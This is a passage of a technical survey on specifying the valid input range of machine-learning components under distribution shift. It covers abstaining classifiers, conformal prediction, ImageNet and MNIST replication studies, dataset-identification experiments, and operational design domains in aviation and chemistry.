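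| A single ReLU unit | poly(D, M) · 2^O(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid network | poly(D, M) · 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| 1-Lipschitz network | poly(D, M) · 2^Õ(m√m · 2^(t−1)/ε) |

The first row is practical in principle. In the last row, a network of depth 3 with ten first-layer units and an ε of 0.1 gives an exponent of about 1,265, ignoring constants and logarithms. Image classifiers are far larger than this network.

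The algorithm also certifies only a model that it fits itself, essentially a polynomial, and not a network that has already been trained. It guarantees that this model does nearly as well as the best network of the given type. For yes/no classifiers, an earlier result that *Iterative Chow Filtering* builds on applies to any classifier, however it was trained, which is closer to what an engineer would want. It compares the ordinary moments and also moments weighted by the classifier's answers, such as the average of temperature times answer. If all of them match, the deployment error is at most about λ plus the classifier's training error. The developer still has to know a class of rules that polynomials can sandwich and that contains a good approximation to the truth.

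### Abstaining on individual inputs

Rejecting a whole batch is wasteful if only a few of its inputs are strange. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the classifier abstain on individual inputs. Suppose a plant thrives only between two unknown temperatures. In the training data it thrived at readings from 18 to 26 degrees, and the nearest readings at which it did not were 12 and 31. It must therefore thrive anywhere from 18 to 26, and cannot thrive at 12 or below or at 31 or above. A classifier that gives these answers and abstains between 12 and 18 and between 26 and 31 makes no errors at any temperature.

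Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to more complicated rules:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. If there is none, stop.

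Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, the accepted inputs that h misclassifies make up at most a share ε of the batch. Otherwise the correct rule would have been a suitable classifier in step 2, and the search would have continued. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

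The proof makes no assumption about the deployment inputs. Even an attacker who knows h can choose them, provided Rejectron receives the whole batch before rejecting any of it. Rejectron needs the batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it thousands of times, and the resulting suspicious cluster is visible only in the batch. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture with capitals. A variant of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and mostly rejected capitals.

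The numbers in the guarantee are less impressive. Given n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled deployment inputs, let

ε* = √(8v·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most 2ε* of deployment inputs and rejects at most ε* of inputs from the training distribution. For temperature intervals, v is 2. At 99% confidence, 10,000 inputs of each kind guarantee only that errors stay below 27% and rejections below 14%. A million of each bring these down to about 3% and 1.5%. Actual performance may be much better, but for some classes no algorithm can guarantee that the two rates add up to less than the order of √(v/n).

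The theorem limits rejections only on inputs that resemble the training data. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that a low rejection rate in deployment is impossible in general, since the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q may be very different. If P and Q do not overlap at all, a classifier can reject every deployment input and still meet the guarantee.

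Step 2 can also be very slow, even for simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if the training distribution can be anything, abstaining on single inputs is computationally no harder than rejecting whole batches. A learner that rejects a batch has told two samples apart, and the proof turns that ability into a rule for separating individual inputs. Both tasks are therefore probably intractable even for halfspaces, so efficient algorithms need assumptions about the training distribution. With such assumptions, *Iterative Chow Filtering* gives abstaining learners that run in polynomial time for rules combining a fixed number of halfspaces, at a fixed error and rejection rate.

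### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the correct rule. The split version, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, uses part of the data to train a model and the rest to measure its errors. Suppose a model predicts greenhouse temperatures, and a developer wants intervals that contain the true value at least 90% of the time. The developer runs the model on 19 held-out examples and sorts the sizes of its errors. The rule is to take the error with rank

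⌈0.9 · (19 + 1)⌉ = 18

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 18th smallest error is 1.8 degrees, a prediction of 24 becomes the interval from 22.2 to 25.8.

The guarantee requires the examples, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed collection. The error on the new example is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. Barring ties, the probability that it is no larger than the 18th smallest held-out error is exactly 18/20, or 90%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the intervals are wide.

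The 90% is an average, as a test score is, and photographs taken through a wet lens could make up much of the remaining 10%. The guarantee also stops holding when the deployment distribution changes. If the greenhouse gets a new heater, errors may become larger, and the new error would then no longer be equally likely to have any rank. The 19 old errors can't be used to estimate how much larger it will be.

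In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals, four of them conformal, on seven engineering datasets where the test conditions differed from the training conditions. For example, they trained a model of a power plant's output on the coolest 75% of hours and tested it on the hottest 25%. On new data from the training conditions, the conformal intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the most severe shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

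The twelfth method gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the deployment inputs, and abstains when too few do. On the five datasets where the model had to extrapolate, it abstained on 98% of inputs, which is sensible but makes the component almost useless there. The other two datasets are more worrying. In one, an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stayed in use through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but the relation between the readings and the true carbon monoxide level had changed. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for that change, which λ also misses, so the intervals the method did give had no guarantee.

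Unlabelled deployment data can restore some of the lost coverage if the distribution shift is limited. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate with labels the classifier assigns to deployment inputs. This reduced the loss of coverage on standard image datasets, but the classifier had to list more possible labels for each image.

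### What an integrator gets

A team deciding at which airports to switch on a camera-based sign detector could use a batch method, collecting unlabelled pictures at each airport and running the test on them. This takes much less work than labelling the pictures, and it could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to include in a written range. But the theorems cover much simpler rules than sign detection in photographs. Conformal prediction works with any detector, but it assumes that the new airport's pictures are exchangeable with the old ones, which is what the team doesn't know.

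An accepted batch supports a claim only about the distribution it came from, so accepting pictures from July provides little evidence about pictures from January. When a batch is rejected, the team doesn't learn a reason it could put in a manual. A mismatched statistical moment might show that the pictures are brighter than before, but not how bright a picture can be before the detector fails.

Abstention suits work that can wait. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector of offensive images over each day's uploads and having a person check the images on which it abstains. They also warn against using abstention to make up for poor training data. Commercial systems that classify gender from photographs have been very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, and a version that abstained on those faces would still serve the same people badly, so collecting more varied data is better.

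All the batch methods come too late for some decisions. A designer choosing a camera, or deciding whether it needs a heated lens cover, has no deployment pictures to test.

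## Can a dataset be specified by how it was collected or what it contains?

If samples can't reveal the limits of the data, a developer might instead describe how the data were collected or what they contain. Both kinds of description leave out details that affect a model. Researchers who carefully repeated the documented procedures behind two well-known image collections got pictures that models classified less accurately. Networks can also tell apart large image collections that look much the same to people, partly from traces unrelated to what the pictures show.

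### Repeating the procedure behind two image collections

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. If a written procedure determined the distribution, a model's scores on the old and new sets would differ only by sampling error, which is about a percentage point.

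The makers of CIFAR-10 paid students to pick suitable pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word. Some of these words are hard to guess, such as "stealth bomber", the most common one in the airplane class. The team kept the 25 most common words for each class, which covered more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One member then selected pictures using the students' original instruction sheet, and another checked the selections, as the original researchers had. This produced 2,000 pictures with nearly the same mix of search words as CIFAR-10.

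For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, dating from just after the original collection period. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as the makers of ImageNet had done. Each worker saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The researchers also included original ImageNet pictures in the tasks to measure their selection frequencies with the same workers. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then drew ten new pictures with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

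Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Some examples, in per cent, are:

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, weakest model | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
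| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

All the models date from 2018 or earlier, so the scores are no guide to current ones.

An obvious suspect is overuse of the old test sets, since researchers had been tuning models against them for almost ten years. But in that case the newest models should have lost the most, and they generally lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the trend in percentage points was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

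An improvement in accuracy from 93% to 98% on the old set therefore corresponded to an improvement from about 84.5% to 92.9% on the new one. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues admit that overuse could have inflated every model's old score by the same amount, but they think a difference between the distributions is the more likely cause of the gap between the old and new scores.

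They had trouble finding that difference in CIFAR-10. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures in each set that were hardest for models, and did slightly better on the new ones. A network trained to tell the old pictures from the new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, which is within sampling error of guessing.

That last result is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. Suppose someone guesses "old" whenever ResNet-110 labels a picture correctly and "new" whenever it gets it wrong. They would be right on 93.5% of the old pictures and 14.8% of the new ones, or about 54% overall. A shift that more than doubles a model's error rate can therefore be almost undetectable in a test like this, especially one with only 800 test pictures.

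### How many people picked the picture

Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the ImageNet candidate images, changing only how they used the selection frequency. They checked the labels by hand in all three sets.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
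| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A description such as "photographs from Flickr that most workers judged to show the class" fits all three sets, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. That gap is larger than the spread among all the networks in the study that were newer than AlexNet.

The ImageNet publications don't settle which rule to use, because they omit the level of agreement required for each class and some steps of the algorithm that set these levels. Even knowing the exact levels might not have helped, because nobody could rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012, and a new group may judge differently. For instance, workers in the replication often confused the class "nail" (the metal fastener) with fingernails.

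Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching step caused much of the ImageNet drop. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of how often people in general would select a picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins ten times each. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and seem to match a coin rigged to always land heads, though more flips would reveal the difference. Similarly, some mediocre Flickr pictures happened to please the ten workers who saw them. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered out most such pictures, so a new picture was probably worse than an original with the same score.

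A simple model shows how the number of workers matters. Let the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for the original pictures and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which is shifted towards lower values, for the candidates. If n workers judge each picture, the frequencies in the matched set follow the mixture

n/(n + α + β) · (original) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · (candidates)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the matched set is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, it is 91% like the original, but no finite number of workers gives a perfect match.

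Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that matching the true selection frequencies leaves 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy (± 1.0) unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 4.6 and 5.7 points, so the exact figure depends on the method, but all three methods remove at least half of the drop.

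The older data also support their explanation, which helps answer the objection that they screened their workers more strictly than Recht and colleagues had. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgements per picture, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

Even with the correction, which makes the models look better, the written procedure looks just as incomplete. Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies about as carefully as could be expected, and the averages agreed to within two points. The true frequencies still differed enough to lower accuracy by about 8 points. An adequate description would have needed to include the number of workers and the quality of the candidate pool, as well as the selection rule. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, whose makers did not use selection frequencies.

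### The lost MNIST digits

Missing details can sometimes be recovered. The makers of MNIST took handwritten digits from the larger NIST collection, shrank them and centred them in 28-by-28-pixel images. They prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) set out to reconstruct the whole dataset.

"Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits" reconstructs the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, starting from two published paragraphs about how it was made. These describe fairly exactly which digits to use, but following them gave one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed without mentioning it. The paragraphs are vaguer about the image processing and don't explain, for example, how to crop the original images or how to round the position of a digit's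 centre.

Yadav and Bottou filled these gaps by processing the NIST digits, comparing the results with the published MNIST images, and adjusting the processing until the two closely matched. They also used clues from an unusual resizing routine in some old software. In the final version, no pixel differed by more than 3 on the scale from 0 to 255, and in at least three quarters of the digits none differed by more than 1. About 0.25% of the images were also shifted by one pixel.

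The reconstruction revealed a rounding error that leaves MNIST digits half a pixel off centre on average. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. A developer who prepared new training images from the published description would probably centre them correctly, and so lose accuracy on that test set.

The recovered digits also test for overuse more cleanly than the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets, because they come from the same original test set as the official digits. A small network called LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Other models also did slightly worse on the recovered digits, and their ranking barely changed. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a good test set.

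They succeeded because they had the source images, some of the old code and a finished dataset to check against. The missing steps were also mechanical, so a computer could run them again. The judgements of the original ImageNet workers can't be rerun like that.

### Naming the dataset a picture came from

A description of a dataset's contents can be tested by taking several datasets that fit it and checking whether anything can tell them apart. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros turned this into a game called "Name That Dataset" in 2011. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three newer collections:

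- **YFCC:** 100 million pictures from Flickr
- **CC:** 12 million pictures with captions from the internet
- **DataComp:** a billion pictures with captions from a general crawl of the web

All three could be described as "a large, varied collection of pictures from the web". After training on a million pictures from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

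As a control, Liu and He divided a single collection at random into three parts. A network could memorise which part each training picture came from, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. The networks in the main experiment must therefore have found real differences between the collections.

They also trained a network to tell the original ImageNet test pictures from the replicated ones, and it was right 81.8% of the time. If the two sets are equally large and the network's accuracy is a, the share of originals it labels as original is 2a − 1 higher than the share of replicas it labels as original, a difference of about 64 percentage points here. The network could tell the sets apart this well even though the replication was one of the most careful ever attempted.

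To check whether the networks relied on technical traces such as file compression, Liu and He altered all the pictures from the three web collections, for both training and testing. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blurring, 75.1% with strong random noise and 78.4% with pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the networks used more than technical traces, but could not say exactly what.

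### Putting the differences into words

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out by removing different kinds of information from the pictures and retraining the classifier each time. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so their score on unaltered pictures was slightly lower.

| What the classifier received | Correct, in per cent |
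|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 82.0 |
| Outlines of objects only | 73.2 |
| A paragraph describing each picture | 66.1 |
| A sentence describing each picture | 63.8 |
| A new picture generated from that sentence | 58.1 |
| A list of the objects present | about 52 |
| The picture's average colour only | 48.5 |

Zeng and colleagues used captions written by an AI model to describe some of the differences between the datasets. YFCC has darker pictures, more outdoor scenes and more groups of people. DataComp has more products, logos and other graphics on plain backgrounds. CC is in between, with many indoor scenes.

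Some of these differences probably come from the collection procedure. People tend to upload personal photographs and landscapes to Flickr, while web pages contain many advertisements. DataComp's filtering also kept pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, which may be why DataComp's pictures contain the fewest kinds of object.

The paragraphs preserved about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. That is encouraging for describing data in words, but it required a separate paragraph for every picture, and a description of a whole dataset has to be much shorter. When Zeng and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4o 120 captions from each collection, it named the source of new captions only 52.9% of the time. The classifier also did better with the outlines than with the paragraphs, so the collections differ in shapes and layout that the paragraphs didn't capture.

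### The size of the original picture

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer a less interesting explanation for the high scores. Original pictures about 100 pixels across come mostly from DataComp, while CC is the most common source of those around 640. Liu and He resized and cropped every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and believed this kept the network from using size directly. But enlarging a small picture leaves different traces in the pixels than shrinking a large one.

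Saleknia and Sabokrou tested this idea on three kinds of network, which named the source of ordinary pictures correctly 84% to 87% of the time:

- **Meaningless textures:** They gave the networks computer-generated patterns with no content. At 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the patterns to DataComp. At 640 by 640, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC.
- **Resizing twice:** They shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, to disguise the original size. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
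- **Resizing errors alone:** They shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on these differences were right 88% to 89% of the time, which is better than with the pictures themselves.

The textures are the most convincing evidence, because they had no content for the networks to use. The other two tests are harder to interpret, because shrinking a picture to 112 pixels also removes real detail, and the subtraction leaves fine detail such as the edges of objects, which Zeng and colleagues had found to be informative.

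To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. They sorted the features into three groups without using the names of the collections, then matched the groups to the collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy. This put 46.95% of the pictures in the right collection. They call this near chance, and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. The same method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, so it can separate pictures by content when the content forms clear groups.

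Their conclusion goes too far, because the result is almost 14 points above chance and a simple classifier trained on the same features reached 66.9%. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the gap to traces of picture size that remain in the features. They show that such traces exist by reporting that a simple classifier could often tell DataComp pictures from artificially enlarged copies, while grouping could not.

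However, grouping can also miss real differences in content. Suppose two collections are each half dogs and half cars, but every picture in one was taken in snow. Sorting the pictures into two groups might well separate dogs from cars. That grouping would score 50%, even though anyone could tell the collections apart by looking for snow.

Picture size also doesn't easily explain the results of the caption experiments. A caption contains no pixels, although a blurry picture might lead to a vaguer caption. Zeng and colleagues used the same image generator to turn captions from all three collections back into pictures, and a classifier still identified the correct collection 58.1% of the time. The collections therefore differ both in content and in traces of picture size. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes to the 84.7% accuracy, because a network can often use either one to identify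 the collection a given picture came from.

### Details that nobody thought to record

People who describe a dataset list what they think matters. The makers of MNIST had no reason to mention a half-pixel offset that they apparently didn't know about. A detail like this would take only a line in a description of the processing chain, but someone has to discover it first.

Many unrecorded details are probably harmless. In "Name That Dataset", any difference between datasets can help a network tell them apart, but the original size of a picture may not help a network recognise dogs. Experiments on naming datasets therefore show which differences a network can detect, but not which ones would make a component fail. The evidence from MNIST and ImageNet is more worrying, because there the unrecorded details changed accuracy on the task the models were built for. Models trained on the same data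 can also rely on different details, so a list of relevant details that is complete for one model may be incomplete for another.

Keeping the original data helps because people can notice differences they wouldn't have thought to write down. When Recht and colleagues compared new ImageNet pictures with old ones, they saw that about half of the new "great white sharks" were statues or museum models. They replaced some of these, and reviewing the whole set this way raised one model's accuracy by about 4 points.

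"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" recommends that future dataset creators publish their code, give all annotators a common set of pictures to label, and keep part of the original collection hidden for several years. A hidden part of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy on the new test sets was due to the new pictures, because it would have come from the old distribution without anyone having to describe that distribution.

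## What range can be written down when the inputs are a few measured quantities?

When a model's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as speed, altitude and temperature, developers can write down a range and check whether any input falls inside it. They can limit each quantity separately, limit combinations of quantities, or draw a region around recorded samples. These ranges describe what the developers intended or where they have data. They don't show that the model is accurate throughout, and they can't exclude a condition that nobody measures. In one attempt to compute a range from the trained models themselves, the range accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones.

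### Limits on each quantity

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so operators add up cautious figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA that estimates the weight during take-off. It takes 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals, for a total of 350 numbers.

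The component's operational design domain (ODD) sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. These limits can be narrower than the sensors' range, either because the developers have too little data in some areas or because the model performs badly there. In the second case, the range depends on the particular trained model. Rules compare each input with the ODD. If, for example, one parameter is below some value and another is above some other value, the component marks its output as invalid, and the rest of the aircraft can ignore the estimate.

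Valot and colleagues point out that they can't specify the right output for each input, as they could for an ordinary formula. They set statistical requirements instead:

| Measure | Requirement | Result on 2,110 test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of the maximum take-off weight | below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains | above 80% | 84.9% |

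They also required 99% confidence that each figure for the whole ODD is within 5% of the figure for the test set. They repeatedly resampled the test data and found that the average error should stay below 2%, which is 100 kg for a helicopter with a maximum weight of 5,000 kg. This limit is only on the average error, and it applies only to flights like those in the test set.

Written limits also let engineers prove some properties for every input within them. Valot and colleagues changed the network so that its internal functions have bounded outputs, then calculated the lowest and highest values that each layer could produce given the input limits. This showed that no intermediate result can exceed the range of its number format, so an input within the limits can't cause the kind of overflow that destroyed the first Ariane 5. The proof doesn't show that the estimated weight is right.

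Separate limits on each input accept some records that could never occur. For example, if altitude can range from 0 to 6,000 metres, a record in which the helicopter jumps between those two altitudes every half second is within every limit. The weight estimator's design includes a separate learned detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which might catch such a record. But the detector uses unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), which the draft aviation standard that the project follows doesn't yet cover.

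### A range within a range, and a missing parameter

A component's range usually comes from a larger one written for the whole aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learned component used only during take-off. Its range has two parameters, altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The component has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

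In the example, the developers have too little data on take-offs from below sea level, so they start the model's own range at 0 feet. The component must still handle lower airports, perhaps by passing those inputs to a conventional program. Writing separate ranges for the model and the component shows this gap. If the developers had instead raised the component's lower limit to 0 feet, a reader could not tell whether they left out lower airports because they didn't need them or because they lacked data.

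Even a clear limit can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off and might reach 0.5. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they forgot about them and will discover the omission in service. The limits can also include combinations that don't occur. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within both the speed and altitude limits, but no airport has a runway that high.

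A harder problem arises when the range leaves out a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for an input that is inside the written range but that the missing parameter would have excluded. Their example is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second is at Mach 0.30 in air at 0°C but at about Mach 0.28 in air at 40°C. Suppose the developers collected all their data in cold weather and didn't list temperature as a parameter. On a hot day, the Mach number will look normal, and the model will respond as it would to a slower aircraft in cold air.

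Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty during operation. If the developers had known how to detect it, they would have included the relevant quantity in the range. A monitor may still detect the effects, such as a model output outside its permitted limits. Otherwise, the developers have to find the missing parameter through testing, by reviewing the range, or from data collected in service.

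Data errors can have the same effect. If a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, the input passes the range check, and the model gives an answer for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with one from an independent source. A range check can only test the numbers that reach the component, so it depends on the sensors and earlier processing being correct.

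### Conditions on several quantities together

Chemists have been writing down ranges for statistical models for more than two decades. They use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property such as toxicity from descriptors, numbers that describe a molecule's structure. Under a European law in force since 2007, companies can use these predictions where experimental data are lacking if they justify the model's validity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for such models in 2004. One principle, quoted in *In Silico Studies on Triterpenoid Saponins Permeation through the Blood–Brain Barrier*, is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability".

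The same paper describes the applicability domain as the space in which a model makes predictions with a given reliability. That is close to a model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model is accurate enough. In practice, however, most methods measure how close a chemical is to the training data. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, explain what the common methods miss:

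- **A box** with limits on each descriptor ignores correlations between descriptors, as well as empty areas inside the box.
- **A rotated box**, aligned with the directions in which the data vary most, takes account of correlations but still includes empty areas.
- **The convex hull** also includes empty areas, and becomes difficult to compute as descriptors are added.
- **Distance from the training data** requires a cut-off, and there are no strict rules for choosing one.
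- **An estimate of the data's density** can exclude empty areas, but the user still has to decide how much of the probability to include.

One popular distance measure is leverage, which takes correlations into account. *Predicting rejection of emerging contaminants through RO membrane filtration*, a study of water treatment, gives the formula. Let X be a table with one row of descriptors for each training chemical, and let x be the row for a new chemical. The leverage of the new chemical is

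h = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ

The usual warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of model parameters and n is the number of training chemicals. Sahigara and colleagues count chemicals above this level as outside the domain and say that predictions for them may be unreliable.

For a small example, take a linear model with two descriptors, a and b, each measured from its average, and no constant term. The eight training chemicals are at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and at the same four points with both signs reversed. The two descriptors therefore tend to rise and fall together. The formula becomes

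h = (20a² − 36ab + 20b²) / 76

and the warning level is 3 · 2/8 = 0.75. Three new chemicals give these results:

| New chemical | Within the limits on each descriptor? | Leverage | Below the warning level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Yes | 0.21 | Yes |
| (2, −2) | Yes | 4.00 | No |
| (3, 3) | No | 0.47 | Yes |

The chemical at (2, −2) has an ordinary value for each descriptor, but the combination is unlike any in the training data. The chemical at (3, 3) is more extreme than any in the training data but follows the same pattern as they do.

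In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the fitted prediction is σ²h, where h is the leverage, if the true relationship is linear and the measurement errors are independent with variance σ². Here, this variance is 19 times as high at (2, −2) as at (2, 2). But if the true relationship curves beyond the training data, the prediction at (3, 3) could be badly wrong despite its low leverage. For a neural network, the formula doesn't give the variance, and leverage is just another measure of distance from the data.

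The OECD principle has not led to a common practice. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models that predict disruption of the thyroid hormone system, found that 32 of the models, or about 37%, had no explicitly defined domain. It also notes that no method of defining one is universally accepted. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting whether chemicals damage genes, runs four tests and counts a chemical as inside the domain if it passes any one of them, even if it fails the other three. This makes the domain larger than any single test would. The tool also reports which tests a chemical passed, so a cautious user can apply a stricter rule.

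### Relations learned from a table

A user can't tell from a leverage of 4 what is unusual about an input. In *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) search a table for combinations of columns that stay nearly constant, which can produce readable conditions. In their main example, they trained a linear model to predict flight delays, using data that happened to include only daytime flights. For these flights, arrival time minus departure time minus duration was always close to zero. On overnight flights, the model's average error was more than four times as large.

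Fariha and colleagues find such combinations with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which data vary most and least. Analysts usually keep the directions with the most variation, but this method gives the most weight to those with the least. For each combination, they set limits at four standard deviations on either side of the mean. These limits can also depend on a category such as the month, and a flight in a month missing from the data then counts as a complete violation.

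The four daytime flights in the example have differences of 0, −5, 5 and −2 minutes, which give limits of about −15 and 14. An overnight flight that left at 22:30, arrived at 06:10 and lasted 458 minutes has a difference of −1,438 minutes, far outside those limits. A daytime flight of any length can meet this condition.

A nearly constant combination matters because the training data barely determine how a model uses it. Adding one tenth of the difference to the predictions of any linear model of delays changes them by at most half a minute for the four daytime flights, so the training data give almost no reason to prefer one version over the other. For the overnight flight, the two versions disagree by 144 minutes. Violating such a condition indicates that the training data did little to determine the model's answer.

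However, the condition depends on how the table records time. The table has no arrival date, so overnight flights seem to land before they leave. Adding the missing day changes −1,438 minutes to 2, and the flight passes easily. Developers who noticed the violation could fix the data instead of excluding overnight flights. This is an advantage of a readable condition, but a weighted sum of 20 columns would be much harder to interpret.

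Fariha and colleagues don't look at the trained model. They consider this an advantage, since the method also works when the model is secret or its answer isn't available yet. But it means every model trained on the same table gets the same conditions. A model that doesn't use arrival times might do well on overnight flights, and the condition would still reject those flights.

### Regions built around recorded samples

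Limits on weighted sums, like boxes and hulls, can't exclude a hole in the middle of the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build an ODD that can, by placing a smooth bump around each recorded sample. Each bump gives an affinity, which is 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. For sample i and input x, it is

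α_i(x) = exp(−½ · Σ (x_k − x_ik)² / s_ik²), summed over the measured quantities k

where s_ik is the width of the bump for quantity k. The combined affinity of all N samples is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) · (1 − α_2(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

and x is inside the ODD if α(x) is at least some threshold ζ. For example, if two samples have affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 for an input and all others have 0, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.7. Samples with close neighbours get wider bumps than isolated ones, so a single odd record adds little to the region. To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues use conformal calibration on held-out records. A developer can choose, for instance, that at most 10% of new records from the same source should fall outside.

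They tested the method on data for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. Its inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the aircraft's own rate of climb, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advice. As a test region to exclude, they chose cases where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest point. They built the ODD without samples from that region and checked how many points there it wrongly accepted:

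| Method | Points in the excluded region wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
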